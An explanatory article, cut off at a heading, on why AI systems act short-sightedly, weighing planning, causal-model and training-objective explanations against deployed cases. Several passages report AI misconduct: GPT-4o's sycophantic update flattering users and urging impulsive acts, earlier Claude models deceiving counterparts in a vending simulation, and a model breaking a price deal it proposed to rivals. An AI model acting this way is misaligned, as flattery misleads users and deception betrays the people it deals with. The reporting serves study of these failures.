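# Whether short-horizon behaviour in AI systems reflects missing planning, causal models or objectives

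## What short-horizon behaviour is and how it might be explained

Short-horizon behaviour, also called myopic behaviour, is choosing what is better now or at the next step when another available choice is better over the longer span that matters. Language models sometimes behave this way, and so do agents, which are language models connected to tools and allowed to act over many steps. There are three competing explanations: the model may not plan ahead, it may not know what its actions cause, or its training may never have rewarded long-term results. Each explanation calls for a different fix, so a developer who picks the wrong one can spend a lot of money without changing the behaviour.

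An owner asks an AI agent to run a small shop and make the business do well over the year. Today the agent can hold a clearance sale, which brings in cash by the evening, or keep prices where they are and restock for next month. If restocking would leave the shop better off over the year and the agent holds the sale anyway, it is showing short-horizon behaviour. It would not be if the supplier had shut down and the agent couldn't restock, or if the rent were due tomorrow and the shop would close without the cash.

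An agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts consequences, and it needs to be stated in a particular unit. The decision to hold the sale might take the agent twenty tokens to write (a token is a word or a piece of one), but it is also one step in a task of several hundred, and its effects last a calendar month.

### Four spans

The shortest span over which a system can be short-sighted is the next token. A model that was short-sighted at this span would start a sentence without preparing for how it ends. The next span is the current response, meaning everything the model writes before a user or a tool answers. The third is the whole conversation or task. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, points out that the quality of one turn depends partly on how it shapes the turns after it, so a reply can be helpful taken alone and still send the conversation the wrong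 way. The longest span includes effects on the world after the conversation ends. For example, the price an agent sets for a shop's product can affect what is on the shelves a month later.

A system can do well on one of these spans and badly on another. The shop agent could write a clearance notice whose opening line sets up its closing joke, which takes preparation over dozens of tokens, and the sale could still be a mistake over the month. Or it could complete a forty-step stocktake without losing its place and still leave the shop with nothing to sell in December. We therefore can't judge a model's business sense from evidence that it prepares its rhymes, or conclude from a bad business decision that it writes each word without planning the rest of the sentence.

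### What each stage of training scores

Developers train a model in stages, and the stages score different spans. The training objective is the quantity that a stage raises or lowers.

Training starts with next-token prediction. The model reads a very large body of existing text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training procedure then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly released models, attributes most of a model's knowledge and most of the computing cost to this stage.

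The score covers one token at a time, but anticipating later text can still help the model predict that token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives chess as an example. To predict the next move in the record of a good game, it helps to work out how the opponent will reply several moves later. The essay also cites the architecture of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Later positions can draw on computations made at earlier ones, so errors on later tokens also shape the earlier computations. This stage does, however, leave out the effect of the model's own output, because the text already exists and the model's predictions can't change how it continues.

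The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to produce whatever scores well. In the simpler version, it produces a single response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did this for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them on several signals (whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them), and an update shifts the model towards the higher-rated ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, formalise this as a decision problem with a horizon of one step, where the step is a whole response. The episode ends after that response, and training raises the expected value of r(a), the reward for response a.

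For agents, developers apply the same method to completed tasks. The model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated customer, and a verifier, usually a program, scores the outcome. In the formulation that Zhang and colleagues give, training now raises the expected value of a sum:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R₍T₋₁₎

Here R with a subscript is the reward at that step, T is the number of steps in the task, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. The value of an outcome is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. Most of the rewards may be zero, with the main reward given when the task is completed.

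In this formula, γ and T both limit how far ahead training counts. With γ at 0.9, an outcome thirty steps away keeps about 4% of its value, and at 0.99 it keeps about 74%. The limit set by T is easier to overlook. Anything that happens after step T counts for nothing, whatever the value of γ. If every practice task for the shop agent ended at closing time, an order for next month's stock would count only as a cost.

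Not every developer follows this order. *K2-Horizon* places reinforcement learning on task outcomes directly after next-token prediction in the outline for its largest model. OpenAI reports in its documentation for GPT-5.5 that reinforcement learning also teaches its reasoning models to produce a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

In their basic form, none of these stages scores what happens after the conversation. Expected consequences can still affect the reward indirectly, because a person rating a response about stock levels may well think about next month. The reward then reflects the rater's forecast, which may be wrong, and some raters may not make a forecast at all.

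### Three explanations

The planning explanation is that the agent holds the sale because it never works out where either option leads. Planning means working out the consequences of several possible steps and using them to choose the present step. Lookahead is the part of planning that works out future steps, whether or not the agent uses the result. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) look for two properties of a good planner: its present computations serve later aims, and it keeps several possible futures open before committing to one.

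In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning does not plan ahead. They treat it as a greedy policy, which takes whichever action has the highest score at the current step. They prove that for any scoring rule that ranks one action above another, there is an environment where the greedy choice earns nothing and the best available course earns an arbitrarily large reward. The proof concerns the worst case and does not assume that the score reflects later returns. If the score for "restock" already included next month's profit, picking the highest-scoring action would be far-sighted even without planning at the moment of choice.

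On this view, the solution is to make the model look ahead and use what it finds to decide what to do next. The method Wang and colleagues propose simulates several courses of action, uses their outcomes to choose the first step, takes only that step, and then plans again. If so, the shop agent should not need any new facts about retail to choose better.

The causal-model explanation of short-horizon behaviour is that the agent lacks a causal world model, meaning internal knowledge of how actions change the state of the world that is good enough to predict the effects of actions it hasn't seen before. The agent may have read thousands of sentences about shops that stock up ahead of a busy month and still be unable to predict how a particular price cut will affect a particular shop's stock. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) attributes this gap to next-token prediction, which models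 text rather than the situation the text describes. It lists "horizon myopia" among the failures expected of a system that keeps no running record of the underlying state, though it warns against generalising from its controlled setting to all language models.

In that case, an accurate simulator, a correct account of what each action does, or practice in acting and seeing the results should help. Extra lookahead would do little, because an agent that is wrong about how customers respond to a sale would repeat the same error in its longer-range predictions.

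Under the training-objective explanation, the agent can plan and correctly predicts what the sale will do. It holds the sale because its training rewarded what happened by the end of a response, or of a day. A trained model's learned goal is what its choices in fact favour, which may differ from the training objective. Here the learned goal gives next month little or no weight. *ArCHer* (2024), a paper on training agents over several turns, describes how, in conversation, training that scores single turns often fails to credit an action that looks worse at its own step but helps later, such as asking a question. A model trained this way tends to put as much information as possible into one reply.

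If this is right, fixing the behaviour requires changing what training rewards. *CollabLLM* (2025) does this at the level of the conversation. It simulates how the exchange might continue after a response, and the reward for the response depends on those simulated turns. If the shop agent could look further ahead or had better facts but kept the same goal, it would foresee the empty shelves and still hold the sale.

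### Encoded but not used

A fourth possibility is that the model already has the ability or knowledge but does not use it when choosing. For example, an agent may have information in its internal state that demand will rise next month, yet set today's price as if demand would not rise.

Testing this requires looking inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read information from those activations. The information might be a temporal representation, meaning information about when outcomes occur or how far into the future a question extends. An activation intervention changes the activations to see whether behaviour changes, either by copying in values from another run (patching) or shifting them in a chosen direction (steering). Information is encoded if a probe can read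 it, and used if changing it changes the model's behaviour.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) restates a 2021 argument by Elazar and colleagues that a probe's accuracy shows that information can be extracted from a model, but is no evidence for or against the model's using it. A probe that finds nothing does not settle the matter either. In vision models, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports activations that changed the output when the researchers altered them, although probes could read little from them. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested extraction and use separately in story writing. They asked whether a probe could read the type of event coming next, and then whether steering along the probe's direction changed the events the model went on to write.

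Three studies suggest that an AI system can have the information it needs and still fail to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model gave a wrong answer, a probe could often read the right one from its last layer. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planning system, not a language model, that failed on distant goals although its world model contained everything needed to reach them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examined a small language model whose activations kept time spans in order from seconds to centuries. About half the time, the model still picked an investment that could not pay out by the stated deadline.

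If a model encodes the relevant knowledge but its choices do not reflect it, adding more knowledge will not fix the problem. The fix has to connect that knowledge to the model's choices, and the missing connection may involve lookahead, a causal world model or a temporal representation.

### Two levels of cause

These explanations are partly compatible. Planning and causal world models are properties of the trained model, while the training objective is part of the model's history and may be the reason it lacks planning or a causal model. Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, distinguished between what mechanism produces a behaviour and how the behaviour developed, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies both questions to AI systems. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats explanation by training objective as a separate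 level, with the advantage that people wrote the objective down and can inspect it.

An agent may hold a clearance sale because it does not look ahead, and it may not look ahead because its training never rewarded doing so. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same sale. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* makes this kind of argument when it attributes the missing world model to next-token prediction. In another version of the training-objective explanation, the agent plans well and understands how its business works, but has learned to aim for today's takings. The planning and causal-model explanations are then false, and the repairs they suggest should fail. Anyone who blames training needs to say which version they mean.

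A training objective doesn't fully determine whether a model is short-sighted. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that a short-sighted objective may still produce a long-sighted model. A long-sighted objective may also fail to produce a long-sighted model, for example if the agent never tries restocking during training and so never collects the reward for it. And a model may lack planning for reasons unrelated to the objective, such as its size or the text it learned from.

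Reinforcement learning on long tasks can also change short-horizon behaviour without adding planning at the moment of choice. Wang and colleagues describe this training as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters. A shop agent trained over full simulated years might restock every November because that was always profitable in training, without planning for the busy season. It would appear far-sighted, but could keep restocking in November even if the busy season moved to March.

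## Short-sighted conduct observed in deployed assistants and agents

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing it. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Someone drafting a furious resignation letter may enjoy being told it is excellent, but may wish a month later that ChatGPT had suggested waiting a day.

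OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week after the release, attributes the model's sycophancy to its training objective. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

In its second account, dated 2 May, OpenAI said that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift towards it because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

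This is decent evidence that training was involved, since OpenAI knows what it changed. But it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI reports no version of the update that left out only that reward, and withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once.

We also don't learn what the model predicted about its users. It may have been able to foresee that encouraging an angry person would end badly, but given that no weight. Or it may never have predicted what would happen next, or had a poor idea of how people react to encouragement. The model's reply would get the same thumbs-up in each case. Before the withdrawal, OpenAI also changed the system prompt (the instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. If that worked well, the model could already behave better without retraining, but OpenAI gives no measurements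 of the effect.

OpenAI's own checks had a similar weakness. It tried the update on a small group of users, and metrics such as thumbs ratings and preferences between two responses looked good. These metrics measure immediate approval, so they were unlikely to reveal that training had pushed the model towards it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went with the users' reactions.

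### Answering too early in a conversation

An assistant can also be short-sighted by answering before it knows enough. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) took tasks that models normally receive in one message and split them into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers before it hears about the melting will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

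The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When an instruction was split across several turns, models scored on average 39% lower than when they got it all at once. To check that splitting the tasks had not lost information, the researchers also put all the pieces into a single message as a list. Models then scored about 95% as well as on the original, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns.

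For the coding and maths tasks, Laban and Hayashi compared conversations by when the model first gave a complete answer. The average score was 30.9 out of 100 when that happened in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it happened in the last fifth. Models that answered early did worse even though they had more chances to get it right, since a conversation continued until the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. But the study didn't control when the models answered, so the early answers may have come on different problems from the late ones, and we can't conclude that waiting would have doubled the score.

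Part of the problem arises after the early answer. Later attempts grew longer, and Laban and Hayashi think this is because the models kept assumptions from earlier attempts. The earlier conversation still hurt GPT-4o's performance in a variant where the user restated everything in a final message. The restatement raised its average over four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 93.0 when it got the original instruction in one message.

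Only some of this conduct is short-horizon behaviour. Answering now instead of asking a question qualifies because it favours the present turn over later ones. Sticking to a wrong answer after the missing fact arrives is a failure to revise, which could occur even in a model that plans well.

Each of the three explanations can account for the early answers. Training that scores single turns could produce them, as *ArCHer* argues. A model might also have a poor causal model of conversation, and not expect the user to say more or expect its own guess to influence its later answers. Laban and Hayashi did not tell the models that the information would arrive in pieces, and an assistant that expects the user to leave after one reply could reasonably answer straight away.

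The test gives slight evidence against the simplest form of the planning explanation. It included two models that write out long reasoning before they answer, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and their scores fell about as much as the others', so more reasoning did not help by itself. But the models may have reasoned only about the problem they were given, and not about how the conversation would go.

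In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the models have the necessary ability but misunderstand what users mean. They report that a method for correcting these misunderstandings substantially reduces the loss in performance. This is closest to the causal-model explanation because the model lacks knowledge, though about the user's intention rather than the effects of an action.

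The 2025 results come from older models. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) covers newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, in conversations where users add details, revise them or switch to a different request. Accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% from its single-turn level. Some of this loss does not come from answering too soon, because a model is not wrong to have answered the earlier question when the user later changes their mind.

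The problem is not universal either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, reports that at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that further training closed 75–100% of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance.

### Code that passes today

A short-sighted programmer can make today's test pass with a quick fix that makes the code harder to change next month. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) examines a related problem. It follows six models through 542 programming tasks, each lasting eight turns, with new requirements added along the way. Depending on the model, the code for 40–73% of tasks lost behaviour that had previously been correct, and later turns rarely restored it.

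The losses clustered in certain kinds of request, such as adding error handling or making the program accept a wider range of inputs. A model that satisfies the newest request but breaks an older one might not have checked the effects of its edit, might have predicted them wrongly, or might have learned that only the latest request matters. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, declined much more sharply than the larger commercial models, which suggests that general ability matters too.

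This damage already exists when the turn ends, and anyone who reran the old tests would find it. Those tests don't measure the difficulty of maintenance, because code can pass every test today and still take a week to change months later. To measure that difficulty, researchers would have to keep developing the same program and count the extra work. The 40–73% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models sacrifice maintainability.

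Some coding agents fail in almost the opposite way. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* describes agents, including GPT-5.1, that used up their limit of 100 tool calls when the user's request kept changing. They spent a long time in extended thinking and ran out of time. An agent whose only objective was to finish quickly would have submitted a patch.

### Shops run by language models

The costs of short-sightedness are easier to count in a business. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, tested whether a language model could run a small vending business. *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), IntuitionLabs' profile of the company, reports that the model could handle suppliers, customer requests, prices and stock, but that the first phase made no profit because mistakes and exploitable discounts compounded.

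Giving a discount looks like short-horizon behaviour because it pleases the current customer but costs money later. The model may have done this because it didn't predict that one discount would lead other customers to ask for the same, or because it had learned to be agreeable within a conversation, as GPT-4o did. The business improved in the second phase, after the project introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell from the improvement which problem the first phase had.

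Futurism describes a related trial in a newspaper's offices, in which one agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as chief executive. Starting with $1,000, the business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Press reports like this are weak evidence of how often agents make such mistakes, because the press is more likely to cover an odd purchase like the fish than six months of sensible restocking.

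Simulations are better in this respect because researchers can run them repeatedly and report every run. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gives an agent a simulated vending machine to run. Each sub-task is very simple, so the difficulty lies in sustaining performance, which often deteriorated over long runs. Its successor, Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds complications such as adversarial suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the headline score is an average over five runs, each involving many millions of tokens.

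A low balance on Vending-Bench doesn't necessarily mean that a model plans over a short horizon. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse at the business than its predecessors but behaved better. Earlier Claude models had used deception to try to maximise their balance, and the company found no deception of that kind from Opus 4.8. A model that won't deceive others may earn less while planning just as far ahead.

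Broken promises are similarly hard to interpret. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) describes a simulation in which three models ran competing machines for a year and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It may have taken the extra sales without considering how its rivals would respond. Or it may have planned from the start to get them to keep their prices high while it undercut them, which would be dishonest but not short-sighted.

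The newest and most detailed results come from *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which gave each of five models 40,000 yuan and 20 simulated vending machines to run for 180 days. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and moving stock from there to a machine requires a visit that costs 35 yuan. The instructions tell the agent to maximise its net assets at the end of the run, so any short-sighted conduct can't be explained by an instruction to pursue only immediate results.

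For comparison, Shi and colleagues wrote a conventional stock-control program that sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, allows for delivery times, and restocks each site weekly. Four of the five models ended with less than this program did.

| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Waste rate | Average shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 0.60% | 88.91% |
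| Stock-control program | 210.97 | 0.17% | 64.65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 0.27% | 60.65% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 1.85% | 82.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 0.16% | 32.48% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 0.60% | 42.29% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to short-horizon behaviour. It wasted almost nothing, but its machines stood empty on a quarter of site-days, even though it often had suitable products in the warehouse. Skipping a visit saves 35 yuan today but loses sales afterwards. The agent may not have planned that far ahead. It may have underestimated the lost sales, because the simulator never shows how many customers found nothing to buy. Or it may have anticipated the lost sales but given more weight to avoiding visible expenses.

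Other mistakes in *AutoVend* don't look like a preference for the present. One DeepSeek agent paid for a second visit to a machine a day after the first to add four units, although the machine had made about 5 yuan of gross profit between visits. One Kimi agent kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products and bought 80 more units of a product it already had 2,158 of. Both agents spent money immediately for little or no later return. Checking the stock records would have helped them, but a greater concern for the future would not.

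On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units remained. It fixed the problem but made the same four requests on day 168, which suggests that it made poor use of what it had learned. In 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth in assets was lower near the end than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn, because conditions also changed during the runs.

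The stock-control program has a built-in account of how stock, delivery and spoilage work and a rule for balancing their costs, but it doesn't simulate possible futures before each order. A language model could do worse than the program because it lacks such an account, such a rule or the ability to plan, so the program's success doesn't show that the models lack planning. GPT-6.1 Sol's result is just as ambiguous. Shi and colleagues did not train the models and don't report what each had practised on, so GPT-6.1 Sol may plan better than the others or may have had more practice with similar businesses.

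### Finishing a long task

Many agents now keep working towards a goal for a long time. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures this by how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In July 2026 OpenAI described models that may act on their own for hours, days or weeks, and argued that checking each action separately is no longer enough to work out what goal such a model's actions serve.

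This persistence is evidence against the idea that models in general can't keep an aim for more than a few steps, but it is weaker evidence that they plan. A programmer can finish a long job by running the tests, fixing whatever fails and running them again, without working out where the next ten steps will lead. METR's unit also measures a person's working time, not how long the model takes or how far ahead it considers consequences.

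Completing the task is even weaker evidence of whether the system gives weight to what happens afterwards. A test can ignore everything after the last step, as the training formula ignores everything after T. Two agents can then both get full marks even if one leaves tidy code and the other leaves code that will take someone a week to repair.

In *AutoVend*, for example, the Kimi agent bought its 80 surplus units on day 169. They would have arrived on day 172, too late to expire before the final score on day 180, which counts unexpired stock at what it cost. The purchase therefore cost the agent only about 20 yuan in warehouse rent, but a real owner would still have had more than two thousand unsold units on day 181.

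## Why one short-sighted choice fits every explanation

Most of the short-sighted conduct seen in deployed systems fits all three explanations, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not change that. A simple model of choice shows why. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest value, where the value of an action is

r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + … + gᵈ⁻¹·r₍d₋₁₎

This sum has the same form as the one that training on completed tasks increases, but here g is the agent's own discount factor, and the rewards are those the agent expects, given its beliefs about what the action will cause. The lookahead depth, d, is the number of steps the agent counts, starting with the present one.

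### Three agents that hold the same sale

Suppose the shop's clearance sale pays 10 now and nothing later. Restocking pays 4 now and another 12 next month if the customers come, and the true probability that they come is 0.9. For an owner who cares equally about both months, restocking is worth 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8, so holding the sale is a mistake.

An agent with a depth of 2 values restocking at 4 + 12gp, where p is the probability it assigns to the customers coming. It holds the sale when this value is below 10, meaning when gp is below 0.5.

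| Agent | g | p | d | Value of restocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the owner's aim and knows the facts | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 14.8 | Restock |
| Gives next month half weight | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9.4 | Sale |
| Underestimates demand | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 8.8 | Sale |
| Does not look ahead | any | any | 1 | 4 | Sale |

The agent that gives next month half weight has learned a goal that undervalues the future, as the training-objective explanation holds. The agent that underestimates demand has a poor causal model, and the agent with a depth of 1 does not plan. In the rule, p is the belief the agent acts on, so an agent that encodes the right probability but doesn't use it would look the same as one that never learned it.

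Changing the payoff narrows the possible explanations but doesn't single one out. If restocking pays X next month instead of 12, an agent with a depth of 2 switches to restocking when X passes 6/(gp). The agent that underestimates demand switches at 15, and so does a somewhat impatient and somewhat pessimistic agent with g = 0.8 and p = 0.5. Because the switching point depends only on the product of g and p, it can't be used to work out either one alone. An agent with a depth of 1 never switches, and neither does one with g = 0. Experiments that tell these agents apart have to fix depth, g or p, or measure one of them another way.

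### Why changing the delay does not settle it

Changing how long the agent has to wait tests both its patience and its beliefs about what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose the 12 arrives after t months, and the agent believes that the shop has a probability s of surviving each month. Restocking is then worth 4 + 12p(gs)ᵗ, so varying the delay reveals only the product of g and s.

One agent has g = 0.9 and is sure the shop will survive. Another has g = 1 and expects a 10% risk of closure each month. Both have p = 0.9, so they value restocking at about 10.4 if the payoff is five months away and 9.7 if it is six. Both therefore switch to the sale at six months. Their values also match at every other delay and payoff size. A patient agent that is sure of survival but counts only this month and the next five would also switch at six months. A very large payoff in the sixth month would reveal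 its limited lookahead, but it would not distinguish the impatient agent from the one that expects a risk of closure.

This problem extends beyond shops. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version as a step in a different argument. Suppose one agent has a discount factor of 0.5 and can have any beliefs about its environment. A second agent has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.9, and it believes that eight times out of nine the world will stay exactly as it is, whatever the agent does. The rest of the time, its beliefs match the first agent's. The second agent assigns every policy (a rule giving an action for each situation) exactly five times the value that the first does, so both agents rank all policies in the same order and make the same choices.

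### What economists assume to measure patience

Economists face the same problem when they study decisions about education, work and retirement. They use models in which a person chooses among a few options in each period and has tastes that vary randomly in ways the researcher can't see. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, ask what researchers can infer from the choices about the payoffs and the discount factor.

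Magnac and Thesmar prove that the choices alone cannot rule out any discount factor. A researcher can pick any discount factor, any distribution for the random tastes and any payoffs for one reference option. Exactly one set of current payoffs for the other options will then reproduce the observed choices. They also cite an earlier proof by the economist Charles Manski that a model with a discount factor of zero can always match a forward-looking one. For example, a shop agent that restocks every month may be patient, or it may have a discount factor of zero and value a full stockroom for its own sake.

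To recover the discount factor, a researcher needs a further assumption, such as an exclusion restriction. This is the assumption that something changes the person's future prospects but not the current value of an option. If the person chooses differently in two such situations, the difference must come from the future, and its size gives the discount factor. In the shop, the researcher might compare two Novembers with the same immediate payoffs from the sale and the restocking, but with a festival due to bring crowds to the town in only one of the following Decembers.

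This works only if the two futures differ enough to affect the calculation and the researcher has already assumed a distribution for the random tastes. Assuming that payoffs follow a simple formula, or stay the same over time, can also help. Magnac and Thesmar show that a known final date does not provide the missing information, and neither does an option that ends the decisions for good.

The method also assumes that people correctly predict how their situation will change, which Magnac and Thesmar call "quite a strong assumption". In the shop, this means fixing p at its true value. If the agent might be wrong about how many customers the festival will bring, comparing the two Novembers cannot separate its patience from its beliefs. An economist may be willing to assume that people understand their own careers, but assuming that a language model understands the effects of its actions would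 rule out the causal-model explanation in advance.

### Separating a goal from a way of planning

An observer can infer even less without assumptions about how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how to infer what a person wants from what they do. They describe the person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour.

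One example is a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 for everything else, the greedy planner reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. This works for any behaviour, so even a shop agent that simulates a whole year before placing an order would fit the description of a greedy planner, although it clearly plans.

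That description seems contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations does not exclude it. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the greedy one needs little more than that. A believable account of someone's aims and biases takes a longer program. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives the same behaviour with a program of almost the same length, so one cannot tell from simplicity even whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

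They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that behaviour cannot supply, even if the observer watches the person in more environments. AI researchers are in a somewhat better position. The observer in the theorem knows only the behaviour and the environment, while they can also examine a model's activations, change them, or retrain the model with different rewards.

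Assumptions can narrow the possible explanations even without access to the agent's internals. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), a simulated agent walks around a grid looking for somewhere to eat. It may have false beliefs about which places are open, and it may discount hyperbolically, so its preferences can change as a reward gets closer. For example, it might plan to eat a healthy lunch and then give in to temptation on the way.

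In one episode, an agent heads towards a vegetarian café but ends up at a doughnut shop, although another doughnut shop was closer to where it started. It may have given in to temptation, not known that the closer shop was open, or preferred the shop it chose. When 31 people wrote explanations without knowing what the agent knew, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. In another experiment, the participants had already seen evidence that the agent preferred the café and knew that its beliefs were accurate. They rated temptation the most plausible explanation.

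Watching several episodes also helps distinguish the explanations. Evans and his co-authors built a statistical model that combined beliefs, preferences and discounting. Given two episodes in which the agent chose doughnuts and one in which it chose the café, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human participants also concluded that it did. A version without inconsistent discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The 0.59 figure rose when the researchers assumed in advance that large random errors were less likely. If this method were applied to a language model, the probabilities would similarly depend on which explanations the researchers included and how likely they thought each one was beforehand.

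*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a more encouraging result for single decisions between two options. It shows that choices under uncertainty can reveal exactly how a person trades off two kinds of mistake, even if the person does not always choose well. But these decisions have no later steps, so the result does not show how to separate a discount factor from lookahead.

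### When a shorter horizon gives better results

The three adjustable parts may also affect each other. For example, an agent that knows little about the effects of its actions can have good reason not to plan far ahead.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish the horizon over which results count from the horizon an agent uses for planning. They show that when the agent estimates its model of the environment from limited data, planning over a shorter horizon can produce better long-term results. A planner that searches over a long horizon may find a plan that looks excellent only because of errors in its model. This resembles overfitting in statistics, where a complicated formula fits the accidents of a small sample and then predicts new data badly.

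The formal argument depends on how many policies could be best. If the discount factor is zero and no actions tie for the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be best, whatever the agent infers from its data about the future. As the discount factor approaches 1, almost any policy could be best under some set of beliefs about what actions cause, so an agent with little data can easily pick a bad one.

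Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. With high probability,

loss ≤ R(γ − g) / [(1 − γ)(1 − g)] + [2R / (1 − g)²] × √[log(2SAN/q) / 2m]

In this formula, γ is the discount factor used to evaluate results, and g is the one the agent plans with. R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states the environment can be in, A is the number of actions, and N is the number of policies that could be best at g. The agent has m observations of each action in each state, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − q. The part before the plus sign is the loss from neglecting the future, which falls to zero as g rises to γ. The rest is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, which grows as g rises and shrinks as the agent collects more data. The limit is therefore usually lowest at some intermediate g.

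To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and evaluated the resulting plans with a discount factor of 0.99. The best discount factor for planning was well below 0.99 on average for every amount of data they tried, and it rose with more data. They found a similar pattern in a larger task where the agent had an accurate simulator but could sample only some possible futures. An intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

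Short-horizon behaviour can therefore be a sound response to poor causal knowledge. A shop agent with three weeks of sales records might make more money over a year by ignoring its December forecasts than by trusting them. Making it look further ahead could then worsen its decisions. Better data would give it a reason to extend its horizon, but not if its learned goal stopped at the end of the day. However, Jiang and colleagues prove what horizon an agent should use, and they experiment with conventional planning algorithms. They don't test whether language models shorten their lookahead when their knowledge is poor.

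An agent with an accurate model can also lose little by looking only a short way ahead. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit this loss. An agent could do well in such a task with little lookahead, so its success would be poor evidence that it plans far ahead.

### What success can show about a causal model

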